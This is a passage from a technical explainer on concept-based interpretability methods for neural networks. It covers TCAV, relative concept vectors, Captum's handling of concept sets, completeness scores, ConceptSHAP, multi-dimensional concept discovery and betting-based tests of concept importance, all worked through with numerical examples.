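The high score may have other causes. The vectors for HMA and microaneurysms may overlap, a problem that Nicolson and colleagues call entanglement. The doctors' criteria describe how doctors grade, so a disagreement between the scores and the criteria may mean that the network uses the wrong signs or that the scores are wrong. To tell which, one needs a network whose behaviour is known from another source.

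### The experiment with captions

The caption experiment with zebras, cabs and cucumbers, mentioned earlier, comes close to this. If the captions are always right, a network can classify its training pictures by recognising the object, reading the word or both. Kim and colleagues made the captions less reliable by replacing some of the correct words with random ones, such as "rabbit". At a noise level of 30%, each picture had a 30% chance of a replacement. Each of the four networks was trained on captions with a different noise level.

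Kim and colleagues used accuracy on pictures without captions as an approximate ground truth, since a network that relies on the caption should do worse on them. They then trained concept vectors for the picture, using each class's images, and for the caption, using images in which they kept the caption and shuffled all the other pixels.

The networks kept their accuracy on cabs, and the picture concept scored higher than the caption concept at every noise level. For cucumbers, the networks sometimes relied on the caption and sometimes on the picture, and the picture concept's score rose with accuracy. Kim and colleagues report that the scores closely matched the ground truth.

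The TCAV paper compared these scores with saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most influence a network's output. In an experiment, 50 people looked at maps from the same networks and rated how important the picture and the caption were. The maps led them to the correct concept only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Nobody in the experiment saw TCAV scores, so we do not know whether people would have interpreted those any better.

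The caption experiment supports the limited claim that when a network relies on one of two very different cues, comparing their TCAV scores can reveal which one. The cucumber results are the most useful part, because a method that always scored the picture higher would have failed there.

Two concepts and three classes are too few to support much more. Guessing would pick the right concept half the time. Both concepts were cues that the networks could plausibly use, so the test had no irrelevant concept that might have produced a false positive. A picture and a caption also have much less in common than stripes and zigzags. The ground truth and the scores aren't on a common scale, either. If a network keeps 90% of its accuracy without captions, we can infer that the picture matters a lot, but not whether its TCAV score should be 0.7 or 1.0.

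### Harder tests with known answers

*Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (2019) uses a similar idea on a larger scale, with pictures made by pasting an object, such as a dog, into a photograph of a scene. One network learns to name the objects and another learns to name the scenes. When only the scene is left, the object network's accuracy falls to 9.7%, about chance for ten classes, so objects matter more to it than scenes do. The collection has ten kinds of object, ten kinds of scene and about 100,000 images, according to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022). It would allow a much larger version of the caption experiment, but the two cues would still be easy to tell apart.

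Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, set a task closer to what analysts face in practice. They used seven signs that dermatologists look for in skin lesions, such as streaks and a blue-whitish veil, and trained 16 networks, each to detect one sign from a subset of four. They paired every training image that showed the target sign with one that lacked it but was similar in the other six, so learning the other signs would have helped the networks little.

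A network passed if, in at least six of eight settings, its target sign got the highest mean TCAV score of the seven and differed significantly from random vectors. The settings combined two layers, two ways of choosing concept images and two groups of test images. Eleven of the 16 networks passed, all of them ResNet-50s. The five that failed were one ResNet-50 and all four vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches.

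This is far better than chance, since a random ranking would put the target first only one time in seven. But the test somewhat favoured TCAV, because the same model supplied the labels for training the networks and for choosing the concept images. Rahman and colleagues also averaged activations over all positions in the image before training the vectors, so other versions of TCAV might do better or worse.

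Their comparison of retrained networks is more worrying for anyone who wants to rank concepts. They compared the concept scores of networks that differed only in the random seed used for training, using a rank correlation, which is 1 if two orderings agree completely and about 0 if they are unrelated. The average was 0.32 for TCAV. This low figure probably comes mostly from the method rather than from real differences in the concepts the networks used, because the average was 0.88 when Rahman and colleagues instead generated images with more or less of each sign and measured how the output changed.

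### Testing one concept against another

The comparisons so far use scores measured separately for each concept. An analyst can also build the comparison into the concept vector by training the vector for "striped" against dotted photographs rather than random ones. Kim and colleagues call the result a relative concept vector.

In their example, they train a vector for each of three textures (dotted, striped and meshed), using the other two as reference examples. The vector for "striped" therefore points from a mixture of dotted and meshed photographs towards striped ones. They used relative vectors like these for many of the 2018 results, including those for zebras and retinopathy, so the high score for HMA at level 1 is relative to other signs of the disease.

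An advantage of relative vectors is that features shared by the concepts largely cancel out. Photographs in a texture collection are often close-ups of a surface, while random photographs show whole scenes. A classifier that separates striped textures from random photographs may therefore partly detect close-ups. If the reference photographs are dotted textures, which are also often close-ups, this feature no longer helps to separate the two sets. *Concept Boundary Vectors* (2024) uses only relative vectors because a linear classifier is more likely to separate two distinct concepts than to separate one concept from everything else.

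The price is that the score answers a different question. Difference-of-means vectors, left at their original length, make this easy to see. The vector from dotted to striped photographs equals the vector from random to striped photographs minus the vector from random to dotted ones. The same subtraction applies to the sensitivities:

sensitivity to stripes relative to dots = sensitivity to stripes − sensitivity to dots

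If the reference set contains equal numbers of dotted and meshed photographs, we subtract the average of the two sensitivities:

sensitivity to stripes relative to both = sensitivity to stripes − (sensitivity to dots + sensitivity to mesh)/2

Other linear classifiers do not follow these formulas exactly, but they make the same kind of contrast. Here are invented sensitivities for five zebra images. The first three columns of numbers use random photographs as the reference, and the last three give the sensitivity to stripes relative to other textures.

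| Zebra image | Stripes | Dots | Mesh | Stripes against dots | Stripes against mesh | Stripes against both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 0.8 | −0.4 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.7 | −0.2 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.9 | 0.8 | −0.3 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.10 |
| TCAV score | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

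With random photographs as the reference, the test measures whether stripes matter, and they do for all five images. With meshed photographs as the reference, it measures whether stripes matter more than mesh, which is true for only one image. Both tests use the same network, zebra images and striped photographs.

Even the number of photographs of each alternative affects the score. Suppose the analyst has 100 meshed photographs but only 20 dotted ones and puts them all in the reference set. Mesh then gets five-sixths of the weight in the average, and the score for stripes against both falls from 1.0 to 0.2.

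A concept can raise the logit and still get a low relative score. Dots score 0.8 against random photographs but would score 0 against stripes and mesh, because they raise the zebra logit less than the average of the other two textures. A concept that lowers the logit can also get a relative score of 1.0 if the alternatives lower it even more. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) therefore recommends relative scores for finding the most relevant concept in a set, but not for deciding whether a concept is relevant at all.

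Pairwise relative scores may not even produce a ranking. Suppose three zebra images have the following sensitivities:

| Zebra image | Stripes | Dots | Mesh |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Stripes beat dots in two of the three images, dots beat mesh in two, and mesh beats stripes in two. Each of these comparisons gives a relative score of 0.67, so no texture ranks first. The same thing can happen in elections where voters rank three candidates, because in both cases a majority count ignores the size of each difference.

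A concept's vector depends on the alternatives it is trained against. In their first draft, Kim and colleagues trained a vector for "striped" against other textures, including checkered and knitted ones, and sorted photographs by how closely their activations pointed in its direction. The photographs least similar to "striped" tended to show checkered or knitted patterns, which Kim and colleagues attribute to the choice of references. If the vector had been trained against random photographs, there would have been no particular reason to expect those patterns to come last.

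### How Captum handles a set of concepts

In Captum, the analyst chooses between these questions by grouping concepts into lists called experimental sets. For each set and layer, the library trains one classifier to tell the concepts apart and uses the classifier's weights as the concept vectors. A set with "striped" and a group of random photographs gives the ordinary vector. A set with "striped", "zigzagged" and "dotted" gives three relative vectors, because the default classifier separates each concept from the others in the set.

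Captum's image tutorial compares stripes with zigzags and dots, and also with random photographs. Stripes score far higher than zigzags and dots in all three layers tested, and the tutorial concludes that stripes are essential for predicting "zebra". The comparison with zigzags and dots can show only that stripes matter more than those two textures, so the evidence that stripes matter at all comes from the comparisons with random photographs.

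When a set contains only two concepts, the classifier has a single boundary. Captum uses the classifier's weights as the vector for one concept and reverses their signs for the other, so each concept's scores determine the other's. In the layer where stripes had a sign count of 0.98 and a magnitude of 1.97, the random photographs had 0.02 and −1.97. The low score for the random photographs is therefore not additional evidence that the network is sensitive to stripes.

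The sign count is the TCAV score, but the magnitude can cause confusion because the library's documentation and code define it differently. The documentation gives a ratio between 0 and 1:

magnitude in the documentation = sum of the positive sensitivities / sum of the absolute values of all sensitivities

Captum's code instead computes the mean sensitivity, which can be negative. In the earlier example where the sensitivities to dots were 0.1, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and −2.0, the ratio would be 0.2 and the mean would be −0.3.

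The code also leaves each vector at its original length from the classifier. If the magnitude is 2 for stripes and 1 for dots, the output may be twice as sensitive to stripes, or the vector for stripes may be twice as long. Scaling the vectors to length one before comparing magnitudes removes this ambiguity. A choice of scale still remains, because activations may vary much more along one vector than along another. A step of the same length can then be an ordinary change for stripes and an extreme one for dots.

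Some researchers still prefer magnitudes because they need to know the size of an effect. *CEBaB* (2022), which uses edited texts to measure how much a concept changes a language model's output, replaces the sign count with the raw sensitivity. Its measured effects are differences between probabilities, which lie between −1 and 1, so it also uses the hyperbolic tangent to compress the sensitivities to that range.

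Captum's text tutorial shows that the choice of alternatives matters for language too. It tests whether a network that classifies film reviews responds to positive adjectives. The concept examples are short phrases such as "so good", padded with full stops, and the reference examples are fragments of poetry. A classifier could separate the two groups by the full stops alone. The tutorial repeats the test with five sets of poetry fragments and gets consistent results, but all five sets differ from the concept examples in this way. Negative adjectives padded with the same full stops would be a better reference for isolating positive sentiment. The tutorial also scores only three positive and three negative sentences, so each sign count can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1.

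The choice of layer can limit the possible scores even more. Rahman and colleagues ran Captum with its default settings on the later of the two layers they had chosen in each network, and 95.8% of the sign counts were exactly 0 or 1. In ResNet-50, the only steps after that layer are averaging over positions and a linear function, so the gradient of the logit is the same for every image, and so is the sensitivity to a given concept. If that sensitivity is positive, the concept scores 1 even when the effect is tiny, and several concepts can tie for first place. Rahman and colleagues tested three networks with matched training images this way, and none passed.

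Kim and colleagues suggested in their first draft that analysts could use the last layer by default if they cared only about the final prediction. For sign counts in a network like ResNet-50, an earlier layer is a better choice because the gradients there differ between images, so the scores can fall between 0 and 1.

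## Combining sensitivities into one score for a set of concepts

An analyst can test ten concepts, find that each has a high TCAV score, and still not know whether the ten together account for the network's predictions. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, raise this objection to testing concepts one at a time and propose scoring the whole set. With a joint score, the analyst could judge whether the list is long enough and how much would be lost by shortening it. The scoring method has to handle concepts that overlap and concepts that matter only in combination.

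### Averages and joint counts

The simplest joint score is the average of the separate TCAV scores, but opposite effects cancel out, as with the earlier scores of 0.9 and 0.1. Adding a neutral concept also changes the average. If stripes score 0.9 and the analyst adds a concept that scores 0.5, the average falls to 0.7, even though the network responds to stripes as much as before.

Another option is to compute the share of images on which all the concepts have a positive sensitivity. This share must be computed from the sensitivities for each image, because the separate scores only give its possible range. For example, if stripes score 0.8 and dots 0.7 on 100 zebra images, 20 images lack a positive sensitivity to stripes and 30 lack one to dots. The joint share is 0.5 if these two groups don't overlap, and 0.7 if the group of 30 includes all 20 images from the other.

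Joint counts are hard to compare between lists of different lengths. If ten concepts each score 0.9 and their signs are independent, all ten are positive on only 35% of the images. Counting the images with at least one positive concept tends to give longer lists higher scores. Ten independent concepts that each score 0.5 would reach 99.9%. Like the TCAV score, both counts ignore the size of the sensitivities.

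### Why adding sensitivities counts overlap twice

Adding the sensitivities themselves keeps their size. If the activations move a tiny distance ε along each of two concept vectors, the logit changes by about ε times the sum of the two sensitivities. However, the sum is not a reliable measure of how much of the gradient the concepts account for.

Two concept vectors of length one, v₁ = (1, 0) for stripes and v₂ = (0.6, 0.8) for zigzags, have a dot product of 0.6, which is the cosine of the angle between them. If the gradient is v₁, the sensitivities are 1 for stripes and 0.6 for zigzags, which sum to 1.6. But the gradient has length 1, so the logit cannot increase at a rate above 1 per unit of distance in any direction. The sum is too large because the zigzag vector points partly towards stripes, and that shared part is counted twice.

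To count it once, we can look for the combination c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ that comes closest to the gradient. This combination is the gradient's projection onto the plane that the two vectors span. Taking dot products with v₁ and v₂ gives two equations:

c₁ + 0.6c₂ = 1

0.6c₁ + c₂ = 0.6

The solution is c₁ = 1 and c₂ = 0. The projection has length 1, as it should, and the coefficient for zigzags is zero because their whole sensitivity came from the overlap. For any two unit vectors with cosine ρ and sensitivities S₁ and S₂, the length of the projection follows from

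length² = (S₁² + S₂² − 2ρS₁S₂) / (1 − ρ²)

With more concepts, the analyst solves the same kind of system using the matrix of dot products between all the concept vectors. The algebra is the same as in least-squares regression, but the result is not a standard published TCAV score.

The coefficients become unreliable when the concept vectors are nearly parallel. If the vectors are fixed and the gradient contains equal, independent noise in every direction, each coefficient's variance is 1/(1 − ρ²) times what it would be for perpendicular vectors, where ρ is the cosine between the two vectors. This factor is about 1.6 at a cosine of 0.6 and about 10 at a cosine of 0.95. The noise affects the projection much less, because the projection depends only on the plane the vectors span. The total for a set can therefore be fairly stable even when its division among the concepts is not. Noise in the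 concept vectors is a separate problem, because the tilt of the plane depends on the small difference between two nearly parallel vectors.

The projection also has two weaknesses as a joint score. Its length is never negative, so it cannot show whether the concepts raise or lower the logit. The length also never shrinks when the analyst adds a vector, even a meaningless one. In a layer with 512 units, ten random directions capture about 2% of the gradient's squared length on average, and any 512 independent directions capture all of it. The projection therefore needs to be compared with projections onto the same number of random vectors.

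### Completeness

Yeh and colleagues instead measure how much of the network's accuracy remains when the later layers receive only the information in the concept scores. They call this the completeness of the set of concepts.

The calculation starts with the activations for each part of an input, such as a patch of an image. The analyst takes the dot product of these activations with every concept vector, sets values below a threshold to zero, and scales the resulting list to length one. These lists are the concept scores. A small additional network, g, then learns to turn the concept scores back into activations, and the original network's remaining layers make a prediction from them. In the experiments, g was a two-layer network with 500 hidden units. The completeness score is

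η = (best accuracy from concept scores − accuracy of guessing) / (accuracy of the original network − accuracy of guessing)

If the original network is right 90% of the time, guessing is right 50% of the time, and predictions from the concept scores can be right 80% of the time, completeness is (0.8 − 0.5)/(0.9 − 0.5) = 0.75. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* recommends calculating completeness after an ordinary TCAV analysis and labelling more concepts if the score is too low.

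Completeness can detect concepts that matter only in combination. Yeh and colleagues give the example of an "exclusive or", whose output is 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1. If each input is 0 or 1 with equal probability, knowing all but one doesn't help predict the output, so the incomplete set has a completeness of 0 and the full set has 1. TCAV may miss such concepts. With two inputs a and b, we can write the output as a + b − 2ab, which changes with a at the rate 1 − 2b. That rate is positive when b is 0 and negative when b is 1, so a would get a TCAV score of 0.5 even though the two inputs determine the output.

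Accuracy is a blunt measure, though. *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) derives the best possible accuracy when one yes-or-no concept has to predict a network's yes-or-no answer:

best accuracy = ½ + ½(p₁|m₁| + p₀|m₀|)

Here p₁ and p₀ are the shares of inputs with and without the concept, and m₁ and m₀ are the network's average answers in those groups, counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as −1. Suppose half the images contain stripes, and the network answers "zebra" for 40% of the striped images and 10% of the others. Then m₁ is −0.2, m₀ is −0.8 and the best accuracy is 0.75. Always guessing "not zebra" is also right 75% of the time, so knowing whether an image has stripes doesn't improve the best guess, even though stripes make the answer "zebra" four times as likely.

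The definition also compares predictions with the correct labels rather than with the network's outputs. If the network is 90% accurate, a substitute with the same accuracy can err on different images and disagree with the network on up to 20% of all images. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by measuring how closely the best possible function of the concepts could reproduce the network's outputs.

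### What the completeness experiments found

Yeh and colleagues used completeness to discover concepts and to score them. Their method trains the concept vectors together with g so that the concept scores predict the labels well. Extra terms in the training objective push the vectors apart and draw each one towards a group of similar patches.

The first test of the completeness method used artificial images with up to 15 coloured shapes, of which only five affected the labels. Each discovery method produced five concepts, and eight of the 20 participants, all graduate students, judged each method. They looked at the ten patches closest to each concept and named the shape the patches had in common. Everyone who judged the completeness method identified all five relevant shapes, while the averages for the four alternatives ranged from 2.75 to 3.9 shapes. This is good evidence that the method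 can find known concepts, but the setting was favourable because only the five shapes helped to predict the labels.

The method found 70 concepts in photographs of 50 kinds of animal, and Yeh and colleagues removed near-duplicates, leaving 53. One looked like grass and was important for the squirrel, rabbit and bobcat classes.

For a network that classifies film reviews with 90% accuracy, four concepts reached a completeness of 0.97. If guessing is right half the time, the concept scores alone allow an accuracy of about 89%.

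### Dividing completeness among the concepts

Completeness is a score for the whole set of concepts. ConceptSHAP, also from Yeh and colleagues, divides this score among the individual concepts using Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing a group's earnings among its members. Each concept's share is the average amount it adds to the score, taken over every order in which the concepts could be added to the set.

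Suppose stripes alone have a completeness of 0.6, dots alone have 0.5, and the two together have 0.7.

| Order | Added by stripes | Added by dots |
|---|---|---|
| Stripes join first | 0.6 | 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1 |
| Dots join first | 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Average (ConceptSHAP) | 0.4 | 0.3 |

The shares add up to 0.7, whereas the separate values would add up to 1.1. For m concepts, the general formula is

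share of concept i = sum over A of [|A|! (m − |A| − 1)! / m!] × [η(A and i) − η(A)]

The set A ranges over all sets of concepts that exclude i, and |A| is the number of concepts in A. The factorial factor is the fraction of orderings in which exactly the concepts in A come before i.

The Shapley division is the only one with all four of these properties: the shares add up to the total, interchangeable concepts get equal shares, a concept that adds nothing to any set gets zero, and when several completeness scores are combined in a weighted sum, their shares combine with the same weights. Because of the last property, an analyst can calculate a concept's share for each class and average these shares, weighted by class size, to get its overall share.

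The division gives credit to concepts that are useful only in combination. In an "exclusive or" with two inputs, each input alone has a completeness of 0 and the pair has 1, so each gets 0.5. But a concept's share also depends on the other concepts in the set. If a set contains two copies of a concept whose completeness is 0.6, each copy gets 0.3, and a third copy would reduce the shares to 0.2. A low share may therefore mean that a concept is unimportant or that the analyst has listed it twice under different names.

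With 53 concepts, an exact calculation would require training a separate g for each of about nine quadrillion possible sets, so Yeh and colleagues estimated the shares by regression. *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* describes the time spent training g as a practical drawback even for a single set.

For the film reviews, Yeh and colleagues also checked whether the network reacts to the concepts. They added five phrases typical of a concept to the end of every test review and recorded the average prediction, where a higher value is more positive. Without the added phrases, the average was 0.516.

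| Concept | ConceptSHAP share | Average prediction with added phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Direct criticism of the film | 0.280 | 0.103 |
| Indirect negative remarks | 0.306 | 0.364 |
| Mildly positive remarks, often about the plot | 0.174 | 0.594 |
| Strong praise | 0.141 | 0.678 |

All four predictions moved in the expected direction, but the sizes of the changes do not match the shares. Direct criticism had by far the largest effect on the prediction but only the second-largest share, and strong praise had the smallest share but a larger effect than the indirect negative remarks. Yeh and colleagues suggest that the indirect remarks help with weakly negative reviews that direct criticism would miss. This is plausible because a share measures how much a concept helps to classify the existing reviews, not how far the network's output moves when the concept changes. The printed shares add up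 to about 0.90 rather than 0.97, perhaps because they were estimated by regression.

### Concepts that need several directions

So far, each concept has been a single direction in activation space. But a concept such as "fur" or "car window" may cover a range of patterns that one direction cannot represent. In *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)*, Vielhaben, Blücher and Strodthoff (2023) let a concept be a subspace, the set of all linear combinations of several directions. A line through the origin is a one-dimensional subspace, and a plane through the origin is a two-dimensional one.

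MCD finds the concepts without labelled examples. It collects activations from many positions in many images and tries to express each one as a combination of a few others. Activations that can represent one another form a cluster. For each cluster, the method keeps the main directions of variation as the basis of the subspace for one concept. A residual subspace, perpendicular to all the concept subspaces, covers the rest of the activation space.

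We can then split any activation vector uniquely into one part for each concept and one for the residual. In the last hidden layer of many networks, only averaging over positions and a linear function follow, so the logit splits in the same way:

logit = b + w · a₁ + w · a₂ + … + w · a_residual

Here b is the offset, w contains the class's weights, and a₁, a₂ and so on are the parts of the averaged activations. The contributions add up exactly to the logit for every image, even if the subspaces overlap.

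MCD also has a completeness score for the class as a whole:

η = 1 − |w_residual|² / |w|²

The vector w_residual is the part of the weights that lies in the residual subspace. The score η is closely related to the projection calculated earlier. In the last hidden layer, w is the gradient of the logit, so η is the squared length of the gradient's projection onto the concepts, divided by the squared length of the gradient. Unlike Yeh and colleagues' score, η requires no labels and no additional network.

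Dividing this total among the concepts raises the overlap problem again. If w is the sum of the vectors for stripes and zigzags from the earlier example, its squared length is 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.6 = 3.2. Each concept's own part has a squared length of 1, and the remaining 1.2 belongs to both. Vielhaben and colleagues tried forcing the subspaces to be perpendicular, which removes the shared term. This usually produced one broad concept that covered the whole object and several others that hardly responded to anything.

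Representing concepts as subspaces can greatly reduce the number needed. To reach a completeness of 0.5 in one version of ResNet-50, MCD needed 4.8 concepts on average, compared with 146.7 when each concept was a single direction from principal component analysis. But each MCD concept was more complicated, with 44 dimensions on average, so MCD used roughly 210 directions in total. Vielhaben and colleagues acknowledge that one sufficiently large subspace could reach any completeness but would explain very little.

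For the same reason, a given completeness score does not mean the same thing in every network. With five concepts for the class "beach wagon", the score was 0.89 for one ResNet-50 and 0.49 for another trained with a different procedure. The lower-scoring network was more accurate on the ten classes tested. Vielhaben and colleagues infer that it represents images more richly, so five concepts cannot cover its representation as well.

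The sum is also exact partly because the last step is linear. Suppose an earlier layer encodes two concepts with strengths a and b, and the rest of the network multiplies them. If both strengths are 1, the output is 1. Removing either concept lowers the output by 1, so the effects of removal add up to 2. Adding either concept when both are absent has no effect, so the effects of addition add up to 0. Kůr and colleagues prove that removal and addition agree, and give the right total for the reconstructed output, when the output is a linear function of the concepts plus a constant. For smooth nonlinear functions, they derive an upper limit on the error. In their tests with a nonlinear reconstruction, the limit held but was hundreds to thousands of times too high, so it is of little use for judging the error at earlier layers.

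### A complete set that people cannot recognise

A mathematically complete set of concepts may still mean nothing to people reading the explanation. *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* (Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues, 2025) introduces HU-MCD, a successor to MCD designed to address this. HU-MCD first cuts the images into recognisable segments with the Segment Anything Model, a network trained to outline objects and their parts. It then hides everything outside a segment while the image passes through the classifier, and groups the segments into subspaces as MCD does.

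In an online study, 41 participants saw a highlighted region in an image and had to match it to one of five concepts. They were right 70% of the time with HU-MCD, 31% with MCD, and 43% with ACE, an older method that also groups image segments. Participants could often recognise an individual MCD concept but had trouble telling the MCD concepts apart. Concept contributions add up exactly to the logit in both MCD and HU-MCD, so this property does not guarantee that people can understand the concepts.

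The exact sum can also mislead because it includes the residual. Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, point out that the residual has no interpretation that one could show to a user. They left it out and tested only the concepts and importance values that an explanation presents. Their measure, SURF, multiplies each concept's activation by its importance, adds up the results for each class, and compares these sums with the network's outputs.

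With five concepts per class on a collection of object photographs, HU-MCD picked the network's top class 99.7% of the time. Its probabilities were much less accurate, with an average error of 0.38 on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap, compared with 0.43 for MCD. With more concepts, MCD became more accurate than HU-MCD. Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the seven methods they tested was faithful. Their test is strict because it applies the concepts found for one class to images of all the other classes, but it shows how much of an exact sum can come from its unexplained part.

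### Recoverable information may not be used

Like the accuracy of a concept's classifier, completeness as Yeh and colleagues define it is limited because it measures recoverable information, which the network may not use. Suppose a network recognises zebras by their stripes alone, but most zebra photographs also show savannah grass. Stripes might have a completeness of 0.7, grass 0.4, and both together 0.7. ConceptSHAP would then give stripes (0.7 + 0.3)/2 = 0.5 and grass (0.4 + 0)/2 = 0.2. Grass gets more than a quarter of the total even though the network does not use it.

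Random vectors can score well. Kumar and Ahuja tested several measures on explanations whose quality they knew in advance. The best explanation used the directions and importance values from the network's final layer, and the worst used random ones. The table shows how often the outputs reconstructed from each explanation had the same top class as the network's own outputs.

| Explanation | Completeness-style measure with a trained g | SURF |
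|---|---|---|
| The network's own directions and importance values | 9.0% | 100% |
| Its own directions, random importance values | 9.0% | 97.5% |
| Random directions and importance values | 97.6% | 1.3% |

The completeness-style measure ranked the explanations in the wrong order. This may be partly due to how Kumar and Ahuja adapted it, since g scored about 6% for all three explanations when they trained it with a different loss function. Checking only the top class is also a lenient test, because SURF's probabilities in the second row were badly wrong. Still, the result shows that a trained g can make up for meaningless concepts.

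Post-hoc concept bottleneck models provide similar evidence. These models replace a network's last step with a classifier that uses only concept scores. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tested them on three image collections and found that random directions performed about as well as a similar number of trained concept vectors. Adding random directions also made the original activations easier to reconstruct. We should expect these results, because Kůr and colleagues prove that a set of concepts is complete whenever the activations can be reconstructed exactly from it, whatever the concepts mean.

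An analyst who reports completeness should therefore also report it for the same number of random vectors, with g trained in the same way. If stripes, dots and zigzags reach 0.8 and three random vectors reach 0.75, the named concepts add little beyond random ones. This comparison would not show whether the network uses the savannah grass, because grass helps to predict zebras even if the network ignores it. To test that, the analyst would have to change the grass while leaving the stripes alone and see whether the output changes.

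## Testing each concept given the others

An alternative to editing the savannah grass out of zebra photographs is to compare the network's answers for photographs that show only stripes or only grass. Here are invented results for 1,000 photographs:

| Photographs with | Number | Network answers "zebra" |
|---|---|---|
| Stripes and grass | 450 | 405 (90%) |
| Stripes only | 50 | 45 (90%) |
| Grass only | 50 | 5 (10%) |
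| Neither | 450 | 45 (10%) |

The network answers "zebra" for 82% of the photographs with grass and 18% of those without. Two quantities are independent if knowing one does not change the probabilities for the other, so the answer depends on grass when we ignore everything else, which statisticians call marginal dependence. But the network answers "zebra" for 90% of the striped photographs and 10% of those without stripes, whether or not there is grass. The answer is therefore conditionally independent of grass given stripes. It still depends on stripes given grass, because among the photographs with grass, the share answered "zebra" is 90% with stripes and 10% without.

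On a strict view, a concept is important only if it has conditional importance, meaning that it carries information about the output that the other concepts lack. People who take this view usually also want a guaranteed limit on errors in the list of important concepts, such as a false discovery rate of at most 10%. Testing conditional importance and guaranteeing that limit both require data. In the example, all the evidence that separates stripes from grass comes from the 100 photographs that show only one of them.

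### A forerunner that tested parts of the input

In *Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing*, Burns, Thomason and Tansey (2020, first posted in 2019) treated the explanation of a network as a set of hypothesis tests. They tested input features, such as regions of a photograph, rather than concepts. In one of their examples, an oncologist receives a treatment recommendation and a list of the genes behind it. The activity of different genes is highly correlated, so a method that ignores the correlation may list genes that the model does not use.

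Their basic test replaces a feature with a plausible substitute, drawn from a model of what that feature could look like given the rest of the input. It repeats this K times and compares the network's original output with the K new ones:

p-value = (1 + number of substitutes with an output at least as high as the original) / (K + 1)

If none of 99 substitutes matches the original output, the p-value is 0.01. A correction for multiple tests then limits the false discovery rate. Burns and colleagues also propose a faster test that draws one substitute per feature, but they prove its guarantee only when the features or the test statistics are independent.

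In one photograph of two impalas, the network gave the class "impala" a probability of 0.904. LIME, an older explanation method, attributed this prediction to the impala on the left, but replacing that animal with background lowered the probability only to 0.898. Replacing the impala on the right, which the faster test had selected, lowered it to 0.307.

Burns and colleagues tested whether the original output was surprisingly high compared with the outputs for the substitutes. They did not test conditional independence itself, because it would be false for every feature. A network's output is a fixed function of its input, so almost any change to a feature changes the output at least slightly, and a sufficiently powerful test would call every feature important. The problem is less severe with concepts. Ten concept values do not determine thousands of activations, so the output can still vary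 when all ten are known, and conditional independence is possible.

### Three hypotheses about a concept

Teneggi and Sulam extended this approach to concepts in *Testing Semantic Importance via Betting* (NeurIPS 2024). Their method leaves the network unchanged and needs a vector for each concept. It takes the dot product of an image's activations with that concept's vector and treats the result as the amount of the concept in the image. TCAV instead moves the activations along the vector.

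The method can test three null hypotheses:

| Test | Null hypothesis |
|---|---|
| Global | Across all images, the output is independent of the amount of the concept |
| Global conditional | Across all images, the output is independent of the amount of the concept, given the amounts of all the other concepts |
| Local conditional | For one image, fixing the amount of the concept as well as the amounts of some other concepts does not change the distribution of outputs |

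Teneggi and Sulam illustrate the difference between the first two with the class "dog". The concept "stick" may be important for this class on its own, because dogs often appear with sticks, but it may add nothing once we know about "tail" and "paws".

Suppose we want to use the local test on one photograph of a dog, to see whether "stick" matters given "tail". We first draw many sets of activations that have the same amount of "tail" as the photograph, and pass them through the rest of the network to get a range of outputs. We then do the same with activations that match the photograph on both "tail" and "stick". If the two ranges of outputs differ, "stick" matters for this photograph. The result can depend on which concepts we hold fixed, and the number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the length of the concept list, so Teneggi and Sulam average over randomly chosen combinations.

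### Betting against the null hypothesis

The tests work like a gambling game in which an imaginary bettor starts with a wealth of 1 and bets, image after image, that the null hypothesis is false. If the null hypothesis is true, the game is fair and the bettor cannot profit on average. A large profit is therefore evidence against the null hypothesis.

Each round of the global conditional test of grass begins with a new image, the network's output for it, and its amounts of grass and every other concept. The test then draws a substitute amount of grass from the values typical of images with similar amounts of the other concepts. This gives two records that differ only in the amount of grass. If grass adds no information about the output, nobody can do better than guessing which record has the real amount.

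A scoring function, built only from earlier images, rates how much each record resembles the real records so far rather than the substituted ones. The payoff is

payoff = tanh(score of the real record − score of the substituted record)

The hyperbolic tangent keeps the payoff between −1 and 1. Under the null hypothesis, a payoff of 0.4 is exactly as likely as one of −0.4, so the average is zero. The bettor's wealth changes according to

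new wealth = old wealth × (1 + fraction of wealth at stake × payoff)

If the bettor stakes half their wealth and the payoff is 0.4, their wealth grows by 20%. A payoff of −0.4 shrinks it by 20%, so one of each leaves 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96 of the starting wealth. An automatic rule uses the payoffs so far to set the stake before each round.

The global test uses the same game but makes substitutes more simply. It swaps the amounts of the concept between two images, which breaks any connection between the concept and the output.

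The test rejects the null hypothesis when wealth reaches 1/α, which is 20 at the 5% level. Under the null hypothesis the game is fair, so average wealth can never exceed its starting value of 1, even if the bettor decides when to stop. If wealth reached 20 in more than 5% of games, a bettor who always stopped at that point would average more than 0.05 × 20 = 1, which is impossible. The probability that wealth ever reaches 20 is therefore at most 5%.

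This limit covers every round of the game, so the analyst may check the wealth after each image and stop as soon as it reaches 20. Adding images until an ordinary p-value falls below 0.05 would produce false positives more than 5% of the time. Stopping early also saves the computation needed to generate more substitutes, which can be substantial.

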